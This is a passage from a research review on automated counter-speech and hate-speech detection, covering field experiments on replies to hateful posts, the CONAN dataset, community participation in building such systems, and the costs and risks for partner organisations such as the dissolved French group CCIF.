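| Stock, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Tailored, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Stock warnings worked best. People who received them wrote about one fewer hateful post each, on average, than people who received no reply (p = 0.022). People who received tailored empathy were less likely to delete their post than people who received no reply (p = 0.035). Compared directly with stock replies, tailored warnings led to more hateful posts, and tailored empathy led to more toxic language.

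"Backfire" is a strong word for this result, because no type of reply clearly increased later hateful posts or toxicity compared with no reply. The researchers made 18 comparisons across the three outcomes, so about one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Four did, but none would pass the correction that Hangartner and colleagues used. The safest conclusion is that tailoring brought no visible benefit.

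Bär and colleagues suspect that people recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and resented them. Their experiment didn't include tailored replies written by people, the kind CONAN's operators had learned to write, so it can't show whether the problem was tailoring or machine authorship.

The results also differ on which strategy works. Empathy helped in both earlier experiments, while warnings had no clear effect in the one that included them. In 2024, stock warnings helped and empathy did not. Bär and colleagues suggest that people may have felt freer to ignore appeals to empathy because X had reportedly become more hostile since the earlier experiments. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, an analysis of more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter, instead found the least hate after people stated a plain opinion without insults,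 even if they gave no facts. Sarcasm could also help against organised extremists. However, the analysis was observational, and people may prefer to state plain opinions in discussions that are already calmer.

### Why a persuasive reply may change nothing

The title of *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, July 2026) seems to contradict Bär and colleagues. The researchers used Llama 2, an older Meta model, to answer toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. They tested 36 versions of their program. Some received up to two earlier messages from the conversation, ten of the user's previous comments, or a summary of twenty of them. The researchers also trained some versions on Multi-target CONAN.

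Crowd workers found replies more suitable and persuasive when the program simply received the conversation and the user's earlier comments. They found replies worse with several other ways of adding context.

The findings are compatible because the crowd workers judged how persuasive a reply seemed, while Bär and colleagues observed what people did after receiving one. There are good reasons to doubt that high ratings reliably lead to changed behaviour. The programs also had different information. Llama 3 tailored its replies to the hateful post, whereas the better Reddit replies also drew on the conversation and the user's history.

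One reason is that raters read every reply to the end. Suppose that 100 people who posted hate receive a long tailored reply and another 100 receive a short stock message:

| | Tailored reply | Stock message |
|---|---|---|
| People who read all of it | 10 | 50 |
| Share of those readers who delete their post | 30% | 10% |
| Deleted posts | 3 | 5 |

A rater would probably find the tailored reply more persuasive, and people who read it do find it more persuasive, but the stock message gets more posts deleted. Raters also have nothing at stake, while the person who posted the comment has just been rebuked in public. Even people who sincerely say they would behave better often don't, which psychologists call the intention–behaviour gap.

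People can also change their behaviour without being persuaded. A man who wrote the comment about three headscarves at one school may delete it because his employer might see it, and still believe what he wrote. That may satisfy an organisation that wants fewer such comments, but one that wants to change minds needs evidence beyond deleted posts.

### What happens to the people under attack?

The researchers in the three field experiments did not ask the people under attack how they felt. Deleting a tweet helps anyone who would otherwise have seen it, but the person it insulted may have already read it, and may also read the sender's answers to counter-speech. In the experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, 13 of the 418 answers from senders were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied.

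The head teacher might still be glad that someone objected. To find out, researchers could ask her, or observe whether she keeps taking part in public debate. Bonvallat argues that women change their behaviour online to avoid danger, as they do in the street. If so, whether the head teacher keeps posting under her own name may be a better measure of success than whether a commentator deletes a tweet. Bonvallat acknowledges that she has no figures showing that women in Switzerland receive more violent comments than men.

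Her employer, the Public Discourse Foundation, grew out of Stop Hate Speech, according to INACH's *Public Discourse Foundation*. In 2024 it was developing what Bonvallat called a first-aid kit for people likely to face attacks after speaking in public. Supporters would report the comments and write counter-speech so that the target didn't have to. This could help the target even if it had no effect on the people posting hate, so the kit could be wrongly judged a failure if an evaluation counted only their later posts.

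### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a system made with a community to the same system made without it, and there may be no study that does. The nearest comparisons test only parts of a system. Suvarna and colleagues found that training a detector on community members' labels brought it slightly closer to members' judgements. GPT-2 wrote more varied replies after training on operators' work than on a crowd's. Neither result shows that anyone posted less hate or felt safer.

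A direct test could begin with two teams that have the same language model, budget and deadline. One would make its decisions together with an association of Muslim women, including which comments to answer, in what tone, and when to stay silent. The other would spend the same number of hours with advisers who have no connection to the community, because otherwise any advantage of the first system might come from the extra work.

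The researchers would then find new hateful posts and randomly assign each one to receive one system's response, the other's, or none. They would have to include posts that a system would leave unanswered, because the association may contribute knowledge of when not to reply. They would record deletions, later posts and bystanders' likes, and ask the people under attack about their wellbeing. They should tell only some of these people which system had replied, because knowing that their own association had helped might itself affect their wellbeing.

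Such a test would have to be large. A common formula gives the number of people needed for each system:

people per system = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who delete their post after a reply from each system. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference between p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the association's system gets 8.7% of posts deleted and the other gets 6.6%, the same gap as between perspective messages and disapproval. The study would then need about 2,500 people per system, or 5,000 in all, not counting anyone who receives no reply. The two experiments by Hangartner, Gennaro and their colleagues together had about 3,450 people.

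Even this would test only two particular systems. One might do better because its team had a better engineer, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several pairs of teams. A cheaper version would use one model with two sets of instructions, one written by the association and one by researchers. That would show whether the association's instructions work better, but not whether its continued involvement makes a difference.

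### Is participation owed to people anyway?

Some supporters of participation would involve affected groups without waiting for such results. Bonvallat says AI can serve equality only if women and people from marginalised groups help design it. This still treats participation as a means, but the goal is equality and not only fewer hateful posts. A stronger claim is that affected people have a right to share in the decisions, even if the system works no better as a result.

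If participation is only a means, a team could stop consulting Muslims once a language model predicted their answers accurately enough. If it is a right, the team would have to keep consulting them however accurate the model became, just as a reliable opinion poll doesn't replace an election.

An argument from rights needs a reason why targeted groups in particular should decide how these systems work. One reason is that counter-speech is often written on behalf of the group it defends. "For African Americans, it really hurts" is a statement about other people's feelings, and those people have a good claim to check it before a program posts it hundreds of times. With detectors, members of the group have to live with missed attacks and may also lose their own posts to false alarms. These reasons are better than the all-affected principle, which political theorists often appeal to and which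 holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. A detector also affects the people whose comments it removes, and few would invite someone who posts racist abuse to help set the threshold. Someone whose comment is wrongly removed also deserves a fair hearing, but an appeal can provide that.

A right to decide would require that the association be able to say no, including to the whole project. Labelling comments or giving advice wouldn't be enough. The association would also have to be free not to take part, because a right to participate shouldn't become a duty to read abuse.

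Even if participation is a right, it is hard to say who may use it on behalf of a whole community and how much it should count against other people's interests. Suppose a Muslim association forbids replies that sympathise with the writer's fears, and its system gets 6 of every 100 hateful posts deleted, while the researchers' version gets 9 deleted. The association might reasonably accept this because its members don't want a program to tell a man that his worry about headscarves is understandable. But Muslims who never joined the association would also see the three extra posts left up, and some would prefer the version that removes more. The association would need both numbers to weigh their interests before choosing, so even people who regard participation as a right have a reason to run an experiment comparing the two versions.

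## Why do most projects not work this way?

Three reviews suggest that most researchers build systems without the people affected, even if they agree that those people should share in the decisions. The projects that tried to involve them show what the obstacles are.

### How rare is participation?

Wong (2024), in *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?*, scored 48 systems from 2016 to 2020 against eight ethical principles. These are the results for four of them:

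| Principle | Main evidence | Fully met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Published methods, data and test results | 39 | 9 | 0 |
| Interrogation | Ways for outsiders to test the system, such as shared tasks | 25 | 17 | 6 |
| Privacy and security | Data without identities, or with restricted access | 19 | 21 | 8 |
| Accountability | Participatory design and approval by an ethics board | 0 | 2 | 46 |

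Both partial passes for accountability went to CONAN, the only project that Wong describes as co-created with targeted communities, and nothing else in the review met the principle even partly. But CONAN is a collection of replies, not a detector. It appears twice in the review, apparently because an earlier survey had listed two of its languages separately. One entry lists 1,288 items, the number of original English pairs. The other lists 17,119, which looks like a misprint for the 1,719 original French pairs.

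Working alone, Wong judged all the systems from publications, so a team that worked with a community without writing about it would have scored zero. The review also misses some involvement that teams did report. For example, it lists a crowdsourcing service as the only source of annotators for Zeerak Waseem's 2016 dataset, though feminist and anti-racist activists also labelled the data. The sample ends too early to include Uli, XTREMESPEECH and Nuha. *Stronger Together*, a later paper (Wong, 2025), sums up the review as finding that the systems benefited researchers more than targeted communities. Scoring publications can't measure who benefited, though the claim may well be true.

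Counter-speech research has moved away from anti-hate organisations since it began. Nearly half of the 74 studies that Dinkar and colleagues reviewed reuse existing data, and 66% of those use CONAN or one of its successors. In 26 studies, the authors or other academics labelled or judged the replies. Dinkar and colleagues classified six studies as "consult" on Delgado and colleagues' participation scale and four more, with a question mark, as "consult" or "include", and placed none higher.

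Their tables show that workers from anti-hate organisations took part in nine of the studies. At least five of the nine came from the group in Trento that built CONAN, which means much of the participation in this field depended on one group's contacts.

Dinkar and colleagues searched a computer science database, so they would have missed tools that organisations built themselves. Some of the 74 studies only analysed existing conversations on social media, where a community would have had less to decide. Dinkar and colleagues also count staff of organisations as stakeholders whether or not they belong to a targeted group, so members of those groups may have had even less influence than the review found.

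In *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?*, Parker and Ruths (2023) compared what computer scientists study with what governments, nonprofits and platforms discuss. Almost 90% of the computing papers they found on hate speech were only about automatic detection. They then read 35 English texts by the other groups about responding to hate speech, and noted who appeared in each as victim, wrongdoer, detector, responder or rule-maker. Hardly any of these texts discussed automatic detection.

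In the nonprofits' texts, the wrongdoer was usually a government or platform that restricted people's freedom through surveillance or censorship. An organisation worried about this is not an obvious partner for a team building a better detector. But Parker and Ruths studied public statements and didn't ask any organisation what its staff needed. Hatemeter's partners did want help finding hateful posts, and German organisations that monitor the far right wanted better search tools. The two sides probably do differ, but 35 texts can't show by how much.

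### Money and contacts

Paying people for their time doesn't have to be the largest expense. At €20 an hour, the 540 hours CONAN's operators spent writing would have cost €10,800, which many research grants could cover. A project team also has to find organisations, agree on terms, train people and stay in touch after the funding ends.

Researchers normally have to explain what they will build when they apply for funding, so they often make the most important decision before they have money to pay anyone else to help make it. Hatemeter partly avoided this by including the three organisations as formal partners in the grant.

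Companies have more money, but participation doesn't suit the way they make it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, point out that technology companies profit by taking a product to new users without a matching rise in costs. Participation doesn't get cheaper with scale, because Muslim women in Leeds can't say what counts as abuse in Lagos. If working with one community cost €50,000 a year, working with eight groups in each of 40 countries would cost €16 million a year. A large platform could pay that, though no university department could, so a platform that calls participation too expensive mostly means that it would rather spend the money on other things.

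Even a team with money needs to know people it can ask. Dinkar and colleagues quote a 2024 study that used crowd workers because of a "lack of direct access to expert NGO operators". Dinkar's team chose gender-based violence for its own focus groups because it had contacts in that field. If other teams choose topics the same way, researchers will pay little attention to hatred of groups whose organisations none of them know.

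Researchers repeatedly ask the organisations they already know for help. Stop Hate UK's operators helped write CONAN, tested the Hatemeter platform, reviewed GPT-2's drafts and scored replies from six other programs. The organisation has to find time for this alongside its main work of supporting victims of hate crime.

Some people have no organisation to represent them. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues note in *Power to the People?* (2022) that invitations to participate typically miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no free time or don't belong to the right networks. A project can therefore spend a lot on participation and still hear mostly from people who are used to being consulted.

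### Distress, threats and people who leave

Anyone who labels hate speech has to read it. Wong's 2024 review cites evidence that content moderators suffer secondary trauma, meaning distress from exposure to harm done to others, and get little mental health support. When labellers belong to a targeted group, the abuse they read is aimed at people like themselves, and they have to read more of it as a project relies more on their judgement.

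A team could reduce this burden by having outsiders label everything first and asking members only about posts on which the outsiders disagree, but this would miss the posts where members' judgement matters most, those that outsiders agree on and get wrong. If three outsiders all see a compliment in the comment about three headscarves at one school, no Muslim annotator will receive it. To catch such mistakes, the team would also have to show members a random sample of the posts that outsiders found harmless. Most of those would be harmless, so reading them should cause less distress than a batch of slurs.

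People who are publicly known for this work also risk being threatened. Civic Space Watch's *FRANCE* reports that members of CCIF, CONAN's French partner, received more than 12,000 threats on social networks after the government announced that it would dissolve the organisation. The research did not cause those threats, but they show why some people may not want their names on a project. CONAN's operators wrote anonymously, which protected them but meant that none received personal credit.

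People also leave, as four of Uli's 20 annotators did. In a small project, losing one person can matter a lot. XTREMESPEECH had only two fact-checkers in Kenya, who each checked some of the other's labels, so if either had left, nobody from Kenya could have checked the labels of the one who stayed. A team can prepare by recruiting more people than it needs. It shouldn't try to keep everyone to the end, because the freedom to stop is one of the few protections annotators have against distress.

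### When a platform closes its data

Communities can define abuse and researchers can train a detector, but both depend on social media platforms for posts. When Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, an organisation that had spent months agreeing on search terms for a tool like Hatemeter's would have had no free way to search Twitter with them.

Storing the posts in advance also creates privacy problems. Wong notes that most platforms forbid publishing social media data that identifies people, and 8 of the 48 systems failed the privacy principle. If the stored posts include replies by activists, a leak could expose the people the project is supposed to protect.

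Losing bulk access to data could make researchers rely more on affected people, who receive the abuse and can share it with them. XTREMESPEECH's fact-checkers in Brazil collected passages from WhatsApp groups that outsiders couldn't search. But people save the messages that shock them and ignore many others, so such a collection can't show how common the abuse is, only what it looks like.

### What a good score can hide

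Computer scientists need publications, and a better score on a familiar dataset is quick to produce and easy for reviewers to compare. Parker and Ruths blame journals and conferences for accepting detection methods with little regard for how anyone would use them. They also admit that working with other groups will slow publication. A doctoral student with three years of funding may reasonably decide not to spend the first year getting to know a charity.

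Wong tested whether a model that scored well would also work well in New Zealand. The training data came from Davidson and colleagues (2017), the most cited publication on hate speech that Wong's review had found. The publication had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar but only two in Overton, a database of policy documents. Crowd workers had labelled 5.8% of the dataset's roughly 25,000 tweets as hate speech, 77.4% as offensive but not hateful, and the rest as neither.

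A detector trained on these tweets labelled 89% of the test tweets correctly. Wong then applied it to 10,000 New Zealand tweets a month from June 2018 to May 2023, a period that includes the attack on two Christchurch mosques that killed 51 people. The detector found no hate speech in the 600,000 tweets. If 0.29% of them were hateful, the rate Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter as a whole, it missed about 1,700 hateful tweets.

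Accuracy gave no warning, because a program that never uses the label "hate speech" can still be right about the other 94.2% of tweets. Another score was more informative:

macro F1 = (F1 for hate + F1 for offensive + F1 for neither) / 3

The detector's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for three classes, was 0.59. A program that finds no hate has an F1 of 0 for that class, but it would still reach 0.59 if its scores for the other two classes averaged 0.885. The published figures are therefore what we would expect from a detector that could recognise rude language but not hate.

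Further training on 50,000 New Zealand tweets raised macro F1 to 0.77. In a larger sample of 1.2 million tweets a year, the retrained model classified between 486 and 588 as hateful each year, with no clear upward trend. Yet the Disinformation Project, an independent research group in New Zealand, had read posts on several platforms and reported that hate against LGBTQ+ people was increasing and becoming harsher. Both findings could be right, since much of the hate was on other platforms, such as Telegram. LGBTQ+ organisations might have told a research team which platforms to study before it trained a model.

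Datasets can also focus on the wrong groups. *HateDay* (2024) reports a mismatch between the groups that academic datasets emphasise and those attacked most often online. A team can therefore improve its score on these datasets without helping the groups that need it most.

Building the system can even take time away from the partnership. A Finnish team described in *The Datafication of Hate* how it tried to support municipal elections by monitoring hate speech. According to Wong, the detection system distracted the team from working with its partners. Parker and Ruths want papers to evaluate what happens when someone uses a method, as well as how accurate it is. That would give researchers a professional reason to find partners, although it would favour teams that already have them.

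### When a partner disappears

CCIF's operators wrote roughly two in five of CONAN's original pairs. The French government dissolved the organisation within two years of the paper's publication.

After the murder of the schoolteacher Samuel Paty in October 2020, the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, called CCIF an "enemy of the republic". On 29 October, CCIF's board voted to dissolve the association. CCIF said in its final statement that it had transferred its assets to partner associations that would continue its work across Europe. The government dissolved it by decree anyway on 2 December, accusing it of provoking hatred, discrimination or violence and of acting to provoke terrorism.

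In September 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected the terrorism charge because CCIF had condemned earlier attacks, and because links with radical Islamists did not by themselves prove that it encouraged terrorism. But the judges upheld the dissolution on the other ground, finding that CCIF had for years portrayed the French authorities, without nuance, as fighting Islam. A former director who was still an honorary member had played down or even justified the attacks on the Jewish Museum in Brussels in 2014 and on the newspaper *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015. CCIF had also left antisemitic comments on its social media accounts. According to the ruling, the applicants did not really dispute these facts.

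CCIF had called the government's accusations unfounded, biased or false, and said the government was blaming it for its legal work. In its November 2020 statement *France*, CCIF pointed out that ten years earlier only far-right groups had demanded its dissolution. After the ruling, it warned that France was making opinion an offence. Civic Space Watch reports that several human rights organisations also objected. Amnesty International, whose Italian section had been another of CONAN's partners, said France's procedure for dissolving organisations violated international human rights law. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, objected that the court had treated harsh criticism of the state almost as an attack.

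An organisation that fights hatred should not leave antisemitic comments on its own pages, and the critics don't address that finding in their statements. But the judges also listed CCIF's criticism of the state among the reasons for closing it, which could frighten other organisations that accuse a government of discrimination. In November 2023 the Conseil d'État upheld the dissolution of a second group that campaigned against Islamophobia, the Coordination contre le racisme et l'islamophobie. At the same time it annulled the dissolution of Soulèvements de la Terre, an environmental movement, so it does not uphold every dissolution.

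The ruling was about CCIF's public conduct, not its replies in CONAN. But nobody can now ask the organisation to explain an unclear reply or approve a new use of the data. Hatemeter's training manual still defines Islamophobia in CCIF's words. CCIF says the court's legal adviser objected mainly to the organisation's definition, which included discrimination by the state.

A team can reduce such risks by working with several organisations and agreeing in advance who will make decisions about the data if one of them closes. It should also check how a possible partner treats other groups. But it shouldn't choose only partners that no government dislikes, because that would exclude organisations that accuse officials of discrimination, and they may know things about hate that more cautious ones don't.

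### Who benefits from participation?

Birhane and colleagues warn AI researchers by quoting a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" from "I participate" to "you participate" and ends with "they profit". Participation is extractive if people contribute valuable work but others receive most of the benefit, and nominal if people give their opinions but can't change anything.

Sloane and colleagues call the misleading use of the word "participation" "participation-washing". In their example, cities require developers to hold workshops before a building project is approved, but the developers may ignore what residents say. A team would do something similar if it fixed its labels, budget and launch date and then invited the association of Muslim women to three evening discussions.

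CONAN doesn't fit either description neatly. The organisations set the standards for replies, received part of the grant and got a platform they could use, at least for a while. The researchers got a dataset. About two dozen of the studies reviewed by Dinkar and colleagues used the original or a later version of it. CONAN's operators had no say in those studies, and most of them probably never heard of the work.

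Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. In their view, people who do work should be able to give or refuse consent and should be paid. Consultation should be designed for the particular place and group, and justice requires long partnerships that benefit both sides. They doubt that companies can offer such partnerships, because a company ultimately has to make money from what it builds.

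If researchers accepted only the most demanding standard, though, many communities would get nothing. In three evenings with the association, a team could still learn that its labels force annotators to choose between religion and gender. Such consultation is worthwhile if the team is honest about what can still change.

Birhane and colleagues add that the benefits of participation, such as new skills and a sense of power, are gradual and hard to measure, and that a cost-benefit analysis may miss them. They are probably right, but a company could use the same argument to defend a token workshop. Asking participants a year later whether they would take part again, and what changed because of their involvement, would give some evidence of whether the benefits were real.

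Projects have responded to these criticisms in several ways, the simplest of which is to pay people for their work. Dinkar and colleagues asked their contacts what organisations normally charge for expertise, and paid accordingly. Pay acknowledges the work but gives people no influence over it. ModelCitizens also paid its annotators, but they could not change the question they were asked.

Uli's team made its annotators co-authors, which lets them show publicly what they contributed. Co-authorship is more useful to someone with an academic career than to a helpline worker, and it links people's names to work on abuse. After the launch, Tattle, one of the two organisations behind Uli, worked with feminist and queer groups, so people who face abuse could still influence the tool once the labelling ended.

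Community ownership takes participation furthest, and the best examples in Birhane and colleagues' paper come from language technology. In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. They refused to share the data with companies and insisted that Māori people build any technology that used it and benefit directly. Masakhane is a network of more than 400 people from over 20 countries. Its members voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles and produced 46 tests for machine translation, mostly from English into African languages. Unlike the Māori speakers, they shared their work openly, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies can now profit from it without giving anything back.

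An anti-hate organisation would face the same choice. If CONAN's partners had kept the replies to themselves, they could have decided who used them, but researchers elsewhere would have lost one of their few sources of good counter-speech. A licence could allow free research and require permission for commercial use, but a small organisation would find it difficult to enforce, and could not enforce it at all after closing.

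### What language models change

Large language models reduce several of these obstacles. They can write replies from instructions alone, so a team with little money can bring a working prototype to its first meeting with a community and let people react to real output. The disadvantage is that people who see a working prototype tend to suggest corrections to it. The association might spend the meeting improving the program's tone without discussing whether it wants a program.

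Models can also reduce people's exposure to abuse, but they can't provide access to posts that a platform refuses to release. Researchers can generate posts with a model instead, but these will resemble the hate in its training data rather than the new expressions that members of a group encounter first.

Other obstacles get larger. A researcher can now generate a thousand replies and have another model rate them in an afternoon, so waiting for an organisation to answer an email is a greater professional disadvantage than it was. It is also harder to persuade a funder to pay Muslim annotators when a model can simulate them, even though simulated annotators are unreliable. The scores may also mean less. CONAN and its successors have been public for years, and Dinkar and colleagues suspect, though they call this speculative, that commercial models have trained on them. If so, a model could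 score well by reproducing an operator's reply from its training data.

If they are right, operators who wrote replies for a research project also helped build commercial products, and nobody asked them about that use or paid them for it. Deleting the dataset now would not change any model already trained on it.

Organisations that build their own tools on a company's model also depend on that company's decisions. The company can raise its prices or withdraw the model. It can also change how the model handles hateful text, and a prompt that took weeks to refine may then produce different replies. Models that an organisation can download and run itself avoid this problem, but somebody has to maintain them, and few small charities employ anyone who can.
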